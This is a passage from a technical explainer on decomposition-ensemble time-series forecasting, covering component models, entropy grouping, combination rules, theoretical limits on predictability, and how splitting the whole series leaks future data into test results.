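exactly, so two lags are enough. The factory's seasonal pattern of 6, −2, −9 and 5 needs three, because any four consecutive values add up to zero. After −2, −9 and 5, the next value must be 6. Real components change in height and speed, so such rules hold only roughly.

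Partial autocorrelation detects only linear relationships, and many users of neural networks use a fixed window instead. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *A decomposition-integration framework coupling singular spectrum analysis with a volatility-adaptive LSTM*, forecast the next day's closing price for two American shares and three stock indices. Their model is a variant of the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that carries information forward from one time step to the next. Each component's network took the last 10 trading days as input. The window's length made little difference. For the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 days gave an RMSE between 11.9 and 12.8 index points.

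### Matching the model to the component

The simplest approach is to fit the same type of model to each component separately. The main alternative is to use a linear model for the slow components and a neural network for the fast ones. A slow component continues in nearly a straight line, which a linear model can capture with few parameters, whereas a network can go wrong once the values leave the range of its training data. The case for using networks on the fast components is weaker because it assumes that these components contain nonlinear patterns. If they are mostly noise, a flexible model will fit the noise.

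Some researchers use the data to choose a model for each component. In *A novel mode-characteristic-based decomposition ensemble model for nuclear energy consumption forecasting*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2015) analysed each component's characteristics and chose a model to suit them. *Short-term CO2 emissions forecasting based on decomposition approaches* (2020) compared four models on each component by cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting. The best model depended on how the series was split. With one method, a neural network did best on the seasonal component, and the linear ARIMA model did best on the trend and the remainder. With a second method, ARIMA did best on every component.

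In *A New Forecasting Approach for Oil Price Using the Recursive Decomposition–Reconstruction–Ensemble Method*, Wang, Li and Wang (2023) tried four models on weekly oil prices from 2010 to 2021. They split the prices with CEEMDAN and sorted the components into three groups, from irregular to smooth. The table gives the RMSE for West Texas Intermediate crude, in dollars a barrel, when they changed one group's model and kept support vector regression for the other two. An extreme learning machine is a neural network whose hidden weights stay random.

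| Group whose model changes | Exponential smoothing | Support vector regression | Extreme learning machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular (fast) | 2.05 | 0.63 | 2.58 | 0.49 |
| Intermediate | 1.07 | 0.63 | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| Smooth (slow) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Using a neural network for the fast group and support vector regression for the rest reduced the RMSE by 23% compared with using support vector regression for every group. For Brent crude, support vector regression was best for all three groups, so choosing a model for each group did not improve the forecast.

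Even the 23% is doubtful. The winning combination has exactly the same errors in the selection tables as in the final test, so Wang and colleagues seem to have picked the models by their results in the test period. They also split the whole series into components, including the test period. Without any splitting, support vector regression had an MAE of only 0.39 dollars, against 1.90 for exponential smoothing. Such a large gap on raw weekly oil prices suggests another fault in the test.

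### Grouping components by sample entropy

EMD and its variants can produce ten components from a long series, and training a network for each takes time. Many researchers therefore add similar components together before forecasting. They usually judge similarity by sample entropy, a measure of irregularity that Richman and Moorman introduced in 2000.

To calculate it, take every stretch of $m$ consecutive values and count the pairs of stretches that match, meaning that they differ by no more than $r$ at any position. Call this count $B$. Then count how many of those pairs still match when each stretch is one value longer, and call this $A$. Sample entropy is

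$$\text{SampEn}(m,r) = -\ln\frac{A}{B}$$

Sample entropy is zero if every match continues, as in a perfectly regular series, and rises as fewer matches continue. *An Improved Method of Handling Missing Values*, a paper on medical monitoring, gives the usual settings as $m=2$ and $r$ between 0.1 and 0.25 times the standard deviation of the series. If $r$ is 0.2 standard deviations, only 11% of matches continue in normally distributed white noise, so its sample entropy is about 2.19.

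Lu and Zhang applied this to the CSI 300 with $m=2$ and $r=0.2$, after CEEMDAN had split the index into eight components and a residue. They sorted the eight entropy values into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that keeps each value close to the average of its cluster, and left the residue on its own. The third column below shows the share of matches that continue, $e^{-\text{SampEn}}$, for each entropy value.

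| Component | Sample entropy | Matches that continue | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | 1.847 | 16% | Fast |
| 2 | 2.092 | 12% | Fast |
| 3 | 0.640 | 53% | Middle |
| 4 | 0.522 | 59% | Middle |
| 5 | 0.294 | 75% | Slow |
| 6 | 0.090 | 91% | Slow |
| 7 | 0.036 | 96% | Slow |
| 8 | 0.012 | 99% | Slow |
| Residue | 0.002 | 99.8% | Residue |

Adding up the components within each group left four series to forecast instead of nine. The second component is almost as irregular as white noise.

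Sample entropy has two weaknesses as a guide. Because $r$ is normally a fraction of the component's own standard deviation, a tiny fluctuation and a large one can have the same entropy, although the large one matters far more to the forecast. The ranking can also depend on $m$ and $r$, as *Relative Consistency of Sample Entropy Is Not Preserved in MIX Processes* demonstrates on artificial series. Other papers use different measures. *Predicting regional carbon price in China based on multi-factor HKELM* uses range entropy, which builds on sample entropy. *Multiscale risk spillovers and external driving factors* (2025), on staple food markets, uses the run-length number, which is higher for more volatile components, and then sorts the components into three groups with a statistical clustering model.

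### How component errors add up

The carbon price paper gives another reason for grouping: if a forecaster predicts every component separately, the errors can easily accumulate. Whether they do depends on how the errors relate to each other. Write $e_k = c_k - \hat c_k$ for the error in component $k$. If the components add up exactly to the series and the forecaster adds the forecasts, the error of the final forecast is the sum of the $e_k$. With $\mu_k$ for the average of $e_k$, the variance of that sum is

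$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big) = E\Big[\Big(\sum_k (e_k-\mu_k)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Multiplying out the square gives one term $(e_k-\mu_k)^2$ for each component and two identical terms $(e_j-\mu_j)(e_k-\mu_k)$ for each pair. Taking averages turns these into variances and covariances:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big) = \sum_k \text{Var}(e_k) + 2\sum_{j<k}\text{Cov}(e_j,e_k)$$

The mean squared error also includes $(\sum_k\mu_k)^2$, so small biases in the same direction add up too.

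Suppose the errors in the first of two components are 3, −3, 1 and −1, which have a variance of 5. The errors in the second are −2, 2, −1 and 1, with a variance of 2.5. The covariance is −3.5, so the formula gives $5+2.5-7=0.5$. Adding the errors directly gives totals of 1, −1, 0 and 0, which also have a variance of 0.5. The final forecast therefore has an RMSE of 0.71, lower than that of either component forecast.

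Reversing the signs of the second component's errors gives 2, −2, 1 and −1. Its variance is still 2.5, but the covariance is now +3.5 and the total variance is $5+2.5+7=14.5$. The combined errors are 5, −5, 2 and −2, for an RMSE of 3.81, more than five times as high as before. The component forecasts are as accurate as they were, so a table of errors for each component cannot show how accurate the final forecast will be.

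Errors in the component forecasts tend to cancel when a model assigns a movement to the wrong component, so the forecast is too high for one component and too low for its neighbour. They tend to add up when an unexpected event, such as a cut in oil supply, pushes several components in the same direction.

### Why the fastest component dominates the error

A component's error depends on how much of it the model can predict as well as on its size. If a component has variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between successive values, the best linear forecast from the latest value has an error variance of

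$$\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

For example, if a slow component has a variance of 10,000 and a correlation of 0.9999, and a fast one has a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, their error variances are 2 and 99. The fast component has about 1% of the series' variance but, if the errors are uncorrelated, 98% of the error variance.

The five financial series behave like this. Lu and Zhang found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.12 between successive values in the fast group, so a forecast from the latest value removes less than 2% of its variance. More lags may help, but there is little correlation to use. The oil table above shows the same effect, since changing the model for the fast group moved the RMSE between 0.49 and 2.58 dollars, while changing it for the smooth group moved it only between 0.63 and 0.80.

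Researchers have tried to make the fastest component easier to forecast. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) reports that CEEMDAN concentrates the complexity of a series in the first component. It favors the empirical wavelet transform, which lets the user spread the complexity more evenly over more components. But spreading the noise over more components doesn't make it predictable.

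Lu and Zhang instead smoothed the fast group with singular spectrum analysis, which removed 46% to 58% of its variance. Adding this step cut the RMSE for the S&P 500 by 34%, from 2.04 to 1.34. This improvement more likely came from leakage than from cleaner training data. According to the paper's algorithm, both the CEEMDAN split and the smoothing ran on the whole series, including the test year, so the smoothed value for one day could contain information about the following days. Cleaner data might help a network a little, but the actual price still contains the noise that the smoothing removed, and the model in effect forecasts that noise as zero.

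### Three designs

The most common design fits a separate model to each component and adds up the forecasts. Each model $f_k$ receives only the lags of its own component:

$$\hat x_{T+1} = \sum_k f_k(c_{k,T},\,c_{k,T-1},\dots)$$

These models are simple to inspect, and a forecaster can train them in parallel. But every component needs its own tuning and training. In Lu and Zhang's tests, an LSTM on the unsplit series took 81 seconds on average, while the CEEMDAN version took 732 seconds, even after grouping. Training also minimises each model's error separately, without accounting for the covariances, so it does not encourage the errors to cancel.

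The second design gives the lags of all components to a single model, which predicts the series directly:

$$\hat x_{T+1} = f(c_{1,T},\,c_{1,T-1},\dots,\,c_{K,T},\,c_{K,T-1},\dots)$$

The forecaster tunes only one model, and its training minimises the error of the final forecast, including the covariances between component errors. Zuo and colleagues, who compared these two designs on river flow, say that a single model saves time and avoids the accumulation of errors. The drawback is that the model needs more inputs. With 10 components and 12 lags of each, it has 120 inputs, so it can more easily fit noise when the series is short.

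In linear regression, if every component model received the same inputs (all lags of all components), the sum of their forecasts would exactly equal the forecast from a single regression for the original series, because the least-squares coefficients for a sum of series are the sums of the coefficients for each. Any difference between the two designs therefore comes from the inputs that the separate models lack. With neural networks, the training procedure can also make a difference.

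*A New Unified Deep Learning Approach with Decomposition-Reconstruction-Ensemble Framework* (Zhang, Ren and Yang, 2020) presents VMD-CNN-LSTM, an elaborate version of the single-model design. VMD splits the series into four components, and the last 12 values of each form a 12-by-4 table. A convolutional neural network (CNN) makes new series from weighted sums of the entries, using learned weights as an alternative to grouping by entropy. An LSTM takes both the components and the new series, and a final layer turns its output into the forecast.

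They tested it on daily prices of two types of crude oil and on two sets of wind speeds, measured every 15 minutes at a wind farm in Inner Mongolia. The last 20% of each series was the test period. The comparison included VMD-LSTM, which is the same model without the CNN, and VMD-SVR, which fits a separate support vector regression to each component and combines the forecasts by linear regression. VMD-LSTM's RMSE was 34% to 51% lower than VMD-SVR's.

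This comparison changes the type of model as well as the design. On the unsplit oil prices, the LSTM was already much better than support vector regression, with an RMSE of 1.05 dollars against 1.80 for West Texas Intermediate. The two were about equal on the unsplit wind speeds, so the design is a more plausible cause of the difference there. But Zhang and colleagues applied VMD to each whole dataset, so an LSTM that takes all components together may simply extract more of the leaked information.

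The CNN added little accuracy. VMD-CNN-LSTM had a slightly lower RMSE than VMD-LSTM on all four series, but a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance, gave p-values of 0.29, 0.61, 0.10 and 0.07. None is below the usual 5% threshold, although the paper concludes that the new series are important for accuracy.

The third design is one network with a separate branch for each component and a later layer that joins the branches' outputs. VMDNet uses this design, as does *Act Now* (2024), a system for streaming data. *Act Now* splits each input window into its mean, its variance and a normalised remainder, and forecasts each with its own predictor. A combiner then multiplies the variance forecast by the remainder forecast, passes the product through a trainable layer and adds the mean forecast.

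A branched network can treat fast and slow components differently and still train on the final error, so it can learn to make the branches' errors cancel. This requires the final error to adjust every branch. *Act Now* blocks this for the mean and variance branches, so they learn only from their own errors. A branched network usually takes more computation than a single model but less than separate models, since there is one training run but the network grows with each component.

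### Rules for combining the forecasts

A forecaster who uses separate models still has to combine their forecasts. Adding them needs no extra data and is correct when the components add up to the series and each forecast is as good as its model can make it. However, addition gives a poor forecast of the fast component full weight in the total.

Learned linear weights can reduce that damage. The forecaster chooses a constant $b$ and weights $w_k$ to minimise

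$$\sum_t\Big(x_t - b - \sum_k w_k\hat c_{k,t}\Big)^2$$

Suppose a fast component has a variance of 10, its forecast has a variance of 4, and the covariance between them is 1. Adding the forecast with a weight of 1 gives an error variance of $10+4-2=12$, while forecasting zero gives 10. If the forecast is unrelated to the other components, the best weight is the covariance divided by the forecast's variance, or 0.25, which lowers the error variance to 9.75.

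The forecaster has to estimate the weights from forecasts for a period that the component models did not train on. Models look too accurate on their own training data, so weights estimated from that data would give them too much influence. In *A decomposition-ensemble-integration framework for carbon price forecasting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use several models for each frequency band and find the best weights by numerical optimisation, so their method is an ensemble in both senses of the word.

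A neural network or another nonlinear model can also combine the forecasts. Tang, Wang and colleagues used a form of support vector regression for this. Such a combiner could, for instance, learn to give the fast component weight only when the market is calm. It also has more parameters to estimate, often from a short validation period.

### A comparison on traffic flow

Few studies compare decomposition ensembles with ordinary ensembles. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2024) did so in *An Experimental Study on Decomposition-Based Deep Ensemble Learning for Traffic Flow Forecasting*, using data from five sites each in Melbourne, Portland and the San Francisco Bay Area. All the methods used LSTM networks. The inputs were the last 120, 240 or 360 minutes of traffic, and the main task was to forecast the next 10 minutes. The last 20% of the data was the test period.

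They compared EMD, EEMD and CEEMDAN with a single LSTM and two ordinary ensembles, bagging and multi-resolution. Bagging trains 25 networks on random samples of the data and averages their forecasts. The multi-resolution ensemble averages the forecasts of networks trained on traffic counts over intervals of different lengths. The table shows the RMSE for Melbourne with 120 minutes of input, averaged here over the five sites.

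| Method | Average or sum | Linear regression | Neural combiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single LSTM | 62.3 | – | – |
| Bagging | 47.9 | – | – |
| Multi-resolution | 51.8 | – | – |
| EMD | 34.6 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| EEMD | 34.3 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| CEEMDAN | 34.9 | 31.1 | 31.6 |

The decomposition methods beat the others in every case in all three places. With plain addition, their average RMSE in the table is 27% to 28% lower than bagging's, and EEMD with linear regression has less than half bagging's RMSE.

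But the inputs to the decomposition methods contained information about the traffic to be forecast. Zhu and colleagues joined each input window to the 10 minutes that followed, decomposed this longer sequence into components, and only then separated the input from the target. EMD draws its curves through peaks and troughs on both sides of a point, so the last input values of each component depended partly on those 10 minutes. Bagging and the multi-resolution ensemble did not decompose the data, so their inputs contained nothing from that period. The experiment therefore cannot show that decomposition beats ordinary ensembles. Decomposing only the input window would have made the comparison fair.

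The comparison of combination rules is fairer, because all three rules used the same leaked components. Across the three places, linear regression beat plain addition in 127 cases and the neural combiner beat it in 94. Linear regression, the simpler of the two learned rules, was also the best overall. However, the networks forecast only the first five components and left out the residue, so plain addition was missing part of the series. Linear regression can make up for some of this with its constant and weights, which Zhu and colleagues suggest is a reason for its success. Its advantage might be much smaller with a complete set of components.

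## Why easier components might give better forecasts

The usual case for splitting a series is that the components are smoother than the whole and therefore easier to forecast. Feng and colleagues argue that, for electricity demand, a series confined to a narrow band of frequencies is typically more predictable, so a small network can forecast it accurately. Prediction theory's exact formula for predictability confirms that narrow-band components are easy to forecast, but it also implies that even pure noise would split into easy components.

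### The smallest possible error

The formula applies to a stationary series, one whose average, variance and correlations stay the same over time. The spectral density $f(\lambda)$ of such a series describes how much of the variance lies at each frequency $\lambda$, from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ radians per time step. Babayan, Ginovyan and Taqqu (2020), in *Extensions of Rosenblatt's results on the asymptotic behavior of the prediction error*, give the smallest mean squared error of a linear one-step forecast from the entire past as

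$$\sigma^2=e^{M}\qquad M=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\ln\big[2\pi f(\lambda)\big]\,d\lambda$$

This is the Kolmogorov–Szegő formula. In *Szegö's Theorem and its Probabilistic Descendants*, Bingham (2011) traces it to Gábor Szegő's work on polynomials in 1920–21 and to Andrei Kolmogorov, who derived the formula itself in 1941.

Here $M$ is the average logarithm of $2\pi f$, so its exponential, $\sigma^2$, is the geometric mean of $2\pi f$. The variance of the series is the ordinary mean of $2\pi f$. For white noise, $f$ is flat, the two means are equal, and no linear forecast does better than always predicting the series' average. The more uneven the spectrum, the further the geometric mean falls below the ordinary one.

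If $2\pi f$ is 1.9 throughout the slower half of the frequencies and 0.1 throughout the faster half, the series has a variance of 1 and a smallest error variance of $\sqrt{1.9\times0.1}=0.44$. If all the power is moved into the slower half, the values become 2 and 0. The variance is still 1, but the smallest error variance falls to $\sqrt{2\times0}=0$. It is also zero for any other series with no power in some interval of frequencies, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An ideally band-limited component has power only near its centre frequency, so in theory its past determines its next value exactly.

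Such a forecast doesn't need a very long history. Babayan and colleagues cite Murray Rosenblatt's 1957 proof that, for a slow component with power only at frequencies below $\alpha$, each additional lag eventually multiplies the error variance by about $\sin^2(\alpha/2)$. Each lag then removes about half of the remaining error variance if the component fills the slower half of the frequencies, and about 85% if it fills only the slowest quarter.

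The formula applies only to linear forecasts. *Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion* (2020) derives a lower bound on the error of any prediction algorithm. This bound matches the formula when the series is Gaussian (its values follow a joint normal distribution). For other series the bound is lower, so a neural network may be able to improve somewhat on the best linear forecast.

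### Splitting white noise into predictable parts

Suppose a forecaster splits white noise with variance 1 into a slow component, which contains the lower half of the frequencies, and a fast component, which contains the upper half. Each component has no power in half of the frequency range, so its smallest possible forecast error is zero. Adding the two perfect forecasts would give a perfect forecast of white noise, which is impossible.

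The way out lies in how one computes the slow component. The ideal filter for it is

$$c_t = 0.5\,x_t + 0.318\,(x_{t-1}+x_{t+1}) - 0.106\,(x_{t-3}+x_{t+3}) + \dots$$

where the weight on the values $j$ steps away is $\sin(\pi j/2)/(\pi j)$. Tomorrow's value has the same weight as yesterday's. For white noise, a quarter of the variance of $c_t$ comes from values after time $t$. A forecaster who knows the components up to today therefore already holds some information about tomorrow, and with enough past values of the components can work out the rest.

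*Predictability of band-limited, high-frequency, and mixed processes* (Dokuchaev, 2007) proves that no filter can exactly separate the slow and fast components of series in general using only past data. The proof is in continuous time and uses a weaker kind of forecast, which approximates weighted averages of future values. Slow and fast components are both predictable in this sense, so such a filter would make every series predictable, and not every series is.

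White noise cannot be forecast even from the values on both sides of a gap. According to *Distances between power spectral densities*, the smallest error in estimating one value from all the others, past and future, depends on the harmonic mean of the spectrum instead of the geometric mean. For a flat spectrum the two means are equal, so the surrounding values don't help. The perfect forecast is possible only because the decomposition used the target itself.

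The result is different when the split uses only past data. Let the slow component of the white noise be $a_t=(x_t+x_{t-1})/2$ and the fast one $b_t=(x_t-x_{t-1})/2$. They add up to $x_t$, and each has a variance of 0.5. At the origin $T$, the best forecasts of their next values are $x_T/2$ and $-x_T/2$. Each forecast has an error of $x_{T+1}/2$, whose variance is 0.25. So a forecaster can predict half the variance of each component, even though the original series is pure noise.

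But the two forecasts add up to zero, so the two errors add up to $x_{T+1}$. The covariance between the errors is 0.25, so the total error variance is $0.25+0.25+2\times0.25=1$, the same as without a split.

Real components are never exactly band-limited either. *Recursive Discrete-Time Models for Continuous-Time Systems Under Band-Limited Assumptions* (2018) states that a perfectly band-limited signal is impossible in practice, and *Analog Matching of Colored Sources to Colored Channels* (2010) adds that any amount of white noise makes the smallest error positive. The effect can be large. Adding noise with a variance of only 0.01 to the series above with spectral values 2 and 0 raises the smallest error variance for the next noisy value to $\sqrt{2.01\times0.01}=0.14$. The more closely Dokuchaev tunes his predictors to a band-limited series, the more they amplify any power outside the band.

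### What components computed from the past can add

If a forecaster uses only data up to the origin, every component value is a function of past values of the series. Write $C_T$ for all the component values known at $T$. The forecast with the lowest mean squared error is the conditional expectation, and once the forecaster has the past, a function of the past adds nothing to it:

$$E(x_{T+h}\mid x_T,x_{T-1},\dots,C_T)=E(x_{T+h}\mid x_T,x_{T-1},\dots)$$

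A split can lose information, however, for instance if the forecaster discards a component. Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, work out the cost of knowing less. Let $\nu$ be the error of the best forecast from all the information, and $w$ the gap between that forecast and the best one from less information. The error $\nu$ is unrelated to anything known at the origin, including $w$, so

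$$E[(\nu+w)^2]=E[\nu^2]+E[w^2]$$

The poorer forecast stays unbiased, but its mean squared error is higher unless the gap is always zero.

These results concern the best possible forecast, which real models only approximate. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025), a paper on forecasting euro-area figures from national data, divides the error into three parts: estimation error, bias from using the same coefficients for series that behave differently, and irreducible error. Splitting a single series using only past data cannot reduce the irreducible error, but it can reduce estimation error if the model then needs fewer coefficients, and bias if the components supply structure that the model would otherwise miss.

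A comparison can also be unfair without leakage. If a forecaster computes components from the last 1,000 values but gives a rival model only the last 10, the components contain older information that the rival model doesn't have. An improvement might then come from this extra information alone. Giving the rival model more lags would test this.

### Linear regression on components

For linear models one can prove that nothing is gained. Suppose each component is a fixed weighted sum of the latest $m$ values of the series, as with a trailing moving average, and a regression uses the latest $p$ values of each of $K$ components:

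$$c_{k,t}=\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}a_{kj}\,x_{t-j}\qquad \hat x_{T+1}=b+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\beta_{ki}\,c_{k,T-i}$$

Substituting the left equation into the right one turns the forecast into a weighted sum of values of the series itself:

$$\hat x_{T+1}=b+\sum_{l=0}^{p+m-2}\phi_l\,x_{T-l}\qquad \phi_l=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i+j=l}\beta_{ki}\,a_{kj}$$

So a regression on the latest $p+m-1$ values of the series can reproduce every forecast from a regression on the components. If the components are a 12-month moving average and the remainder, and the regression uses three values of each, the equivalent regression on the series uses 14 months. It has 14 coefficients instead of six, so with plenty of data it does at least as well.

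Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved a stronger result for DLinear, a popular model that splits each input window into a moving average and a remainder and applies a separate linear layer to each. If the matrix $D$ computes the moving average of a window $x$, and $B$ and $C$ are the weights for the remainder and the average, the forecast apart from a constant is

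$$B(x-Dx)+CDx=(B-BD+CD)\,x$$

which is an ordinary linear forecast. Conversely, setting $B=C$ gives $Bx$, so DLinear can produce any linear forecast from the window. The split changes neither what the model can express nor the lowest error it can reach on its training data.

Any difference in test results must then come from training. Toner and Darlow compared DLinear with the same linear model without a split, trained in the same way by gradient descent, and with an exact least-squares fit. The table shows some of their mean squared errors.

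| Data | Steps ahead | Exact least squares, no split | Gradient descent, no split | Gradient descent, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 96 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.134 |
| Traffic | 96 | 0.385 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
| Weather | 96 | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Hourly transformer data | 720 | 0.900 | 0.619 | 0.664 |
| Exchange rates | 96 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.084 |
| Exchange rates | 720 | 1.392 | 0.717 | 0.929 |

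On the three large datasets, the split makes practically no difference. On the two smaller ones, DLinear is much better than exact least squares at long horizons, but the unsplit model has even lower errors. The more likely cause is therefore that stopping gradient descent early kept both models from fitting noise. A paper that left out the unsplit model could mistakenly credit the split. The exchange-rate figure of 0.717 also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

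The proof doesn't cover EMD or VMD, which adapt their filters to the data. Their components are nonlinear functions of the past, so a linear regression on those components might beat any linear regression on lags. Any such gain would come from a nonlinear pattern in the series, which a flexible model could in principle also learn from the lags.

### Components that the forecaster observes

Components that are measured separately, however, can contain information that the total does not. A grid operator who has the demand history of each region knows more than one who has only the history of total demand, because many combinations of regional demands give the same total.

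Let $x_t=u_t+v_t$, where $u$ and $v$ are first-order autoregressions with independent shocks of variance 1:

$$u_t=0.9\,u_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t\qquad v_t=-0.5\,v_{t-1}+\eta_t$$

If the forecaster sees both, the best forecast is $0.9u_T-0.5v_T$. Only the two new shocks remain unknown, so the error variance is 2.

If the forecaster sees only $x$, the calculation takes more steps. Hendry and Hubrich note that a sum of this kind follows an ARMA(2,1) process, which means two lags of the series and one lag of the forecast error. Here it is

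$$x_t=0.4\,x_{t-1}+0.45\,x_{t-2}+z_t\qquad z_t=\varepsilon_t+0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1}+\eta_t-0.9\,\eta_{t-1}$$

The variance of $z_t$ is $1+0.25+1+0.81=3.06$, and the covariance between successive values is $0.5-0.9=-0.4$. One can write the same process with a single shock, $z_t=e_t+\theta e_{t-1}$, where $e_t$ is the one-step forecast error. If $s$ is the variance of $e_t$, then $s(1+\theta^2)=3.06$ and $s\theta=-0.4$, which combine into

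$$s^2-3.06\,s+0.16=0$$

The error variance is the larger solution, about 3.01. (The smaller solution would make $|\theta|$ greater than 1, so $e_t$ would not be the forecast error.) Forecasting without observing the parts raises the error variance by half.

Splitting $x$ doesn't recover that loss, even if the forecaster uses the best past-only split and applies the correct model to each component. The forecaster still has to estimate $u_T$ and $v_T$ from the history of $x$. Since the estimates must add up to $x_T$, an error of $d$ in one means an error of $-d$ in the other. The final error is then $\varepsilon_{T+1}+\eta_{T+1}+(0.9+0.5)\,d$, with a variance of $2+1.96\,\text{Var}(d)$. The variance of $d$ is 0.51, which gives 3.01, the same as for a direct forecast from $x$.

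The 1.4 that multiplies $d$ is the difference between the two coefficients. If the coefficients were equal, misjudging how $x_T$ divides between the parts would not affect the forecast, and seeing the parts separately would not improve it.

### What economists found about totals and their parts

Economists have long compared ways of forecasting a total, such as inflation, when they also have data on its parts. They can forecast each part and add up the results, or forecast the total with a single model that uses past values of all the parts. Hendry and Hubrich show that the two methods give the same forecast if the forecaster knows the true process, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. In that case, the advantage over using only the total's own history comes from the data on the parts, not from forecasting them separately.

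Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, tested how much of this advantage remains when the forecaster has to estimate the model. He simulated five independent autoregressions and their weighted average, with weights that varied slightly, 5,000 times per setting. He added the parts one by one to a model of the average. The table gives the one-step results with 100 observations, compared with a model that uses only the average's own lags.

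| Coefficients of the five parts | Effect of adding the parts |
|---|---|
| All 0.8 | Errors rise, and rise further with each added part |
| 0.95, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | With one lag, errors fall and are lowest with two parts. With four lags, using more than one part makes the forecast worse than using none |
| 0.9, −0.9, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | Errors fall, even with four lags of all five parts |

With 250 observations, the losses when the coefficients were equal were much smaller, which is consistent with estimation error causing them. Forecasts six steps ahead usually gained little, even when the parts differed strongly. This is expected for stationary series, because every good forecast approaches the long-run average as the horizon grows.

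His test on monthly unemployment in the euro area had a similar outcome. Adding the German rate to a model of the overall rate made the forecasts substantially better. Also adding the French, Spanish and Italian rates made the errors much larger than with the German rate alone. For inflation, he found no impressive improvement from national data. Hendry and Hubrich also had mixed results for inflation in the euro area and the United States.

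Forecasting observed parts separately, such as regions or sectors, helps when the parts behave differently, there is enough data to estimate their models, and the horizon is short. Modelling the components of a split series introduces the same estimation error, but the components contain no new data to offset it. Evidence that regional or sectoral data improve a forecast therefore does not show that EMD or VMD would.

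### When a gain is plausible

Splitting a series using only past data can still help a real model, provided the series is somewhat predictable. Price changes in an efficient market are barely predictable.

Strong seasonality is the clearest case where a split might help. Bingham describes the Wold decomposition, which divides any stationary series into a part that the distant past determines completely and a part driven by new shocks. A pattern that repeats exactly belongs to the determined part, so in theory it adds nothing to the smallest achievable forecast error. But a model has to find the pattern first. Hourly electricity demand has a weekly cycle, and if a network receives only the last 24 hours of demand, its input may not show whether tomorrow is a Saturday. A seasonal component estimated from earlier weeks supplies this information, though demand at the same hour a week earlier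 would supply much of it without a split.

In a short sample, the benefit of estimating fewer coefficients can outweigh any loss of information. As a rule of thumb, estimating $q$ regression coefficients from $n$ observations raises the error variance by $q/n$. With 120 months of data, a regression on 24 lags therefore raises it by about 20%. The forecaster could instead split the series into four components using trailing averages over 3, 12 and 24 months: the latest value minus the 3-month average, the 3-month minus the 12-month average, the 12-month minus the 24-month average, and the 24-month average itself. A regression on the latest value of each component raises the error variance by only about 3%. The split then gives better forecasts if restricting the model in this way adds less to the error variance than the difference of 17 percentage points. With 240 months, the difference is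 only about 8 points.

Distinct time scales help for a related reason. Suppose a series is the sum of a slow autoregression, with a coefficient of 0.99 and shocks of variance 0.01, and white noise with variance 1. The latest value is mostly noise, so a good forecast must average many past values to estimate the slow level. A model that uses only the latest value has an error variance of 1.34. The forecaster can instead compute a slow component by averaging past values with weights that shrink by 9.6% for each step back. A model with a single coefficient on that component has an error variance of 1.10, the lowest possible. If the slow and fast parts moved at similar speeds, no simple average would separate them so well.

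The benefit also depends on the model that receives the components. In the network built by Feng and colleagues, splitting the series helped only when the components had separate branches. A variant that merged the information from all components before a single forecasting stage had a mean squared error of 0.274 for Polish electricity demand, worse than the 0.249 of the network without a split, although the merged variant's results varied considerably between runs.

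Splitting can improve a weak base model the most. In the example with a slow level plus noise, it lowers the error variance of the one-lag model by 18%. A regression on 20 lags of the unsplit series, with known coefficients, comes within about 0.2% of the best possible forecast, so the same split would show almost no gain against that benchmark.

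## How a split can reveal the future

The gains described so far assume that the forecaster computes every component only from data up to the forecast origin. Many researchers instead split the whole series into components and then divide those into a training and a test period. This can make the test unfair even though the models receive only component values dated at or before the origin, because those values can depend on later data.

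### Recovering the next value from an average

Take the simplest kind of smooth component, a centred three-point average:

$$m_t=\frac{x_{t-1}+x_t+x_{t+1}}{3}$$

Anyone who knows $m_t$, $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ can solve this for the next value:

$$x_{t+1}=3m_t-x_t-x_{t-1}$$

Suppose the series records the rolls of a fair die, which nobody can predict. The last two rolls were 2 and 5, and the three-roll average centred on the latest roll is 4. The next roll must be $12-5-2=5$, because the average in the input already includes it.

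The model doesn't need the original series for this. If the components are $m_t$ and the remainder $r_t=x_t-m_t$, replacing each $x$ by $m+r$ gives

$$x_{t+1}=2m_t-m_{t-1}-r_t-r_{t-1}$$

A linear regression on two lags of each component can therefore forecast pure noise without error, in the test period as well as in training.

Separate models for the two components also benefit, although neither model receives the other component. For white noise with variance 1, the best forecast of $m_{t+1}$ from $m_t$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}m_t$, and the best forecast of $r_{t+1}$ from $r_t$ is $-\tfrac{2}{3}r_t$. The sum of these forecasts has an error variance of 0.56, although no forecast that uses only past values can get below 1. With two lags in each model the error variance falls to 0.30, and it approaches zero as more lags are added.

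Wider averages reveal values further ahead. With a centred five-point average, the change from one average to the next is

$$m_t-m_{t-1}=\frac{x_{t+2}-x_{t-3}}{5}$$

so two averages and one old value are enough to work out $x_{t+2}$. Leakage can therefore help several steps ahead, as it seems to have done for the VMD model on the Wei River.

### Why the common methods use later data

A moving average is one example of a linear filter, which computes each component value as a weighted sum of the series:

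$$c_t=\sum_j g(j)\,x_{t-j}$$

Weights with a positive $j$ apply to past values, and weights with a negative $j$ apply to future values. If any weight on a future value is nonzero, the component is two-sided, and splitting the whole series puts future data into that component.

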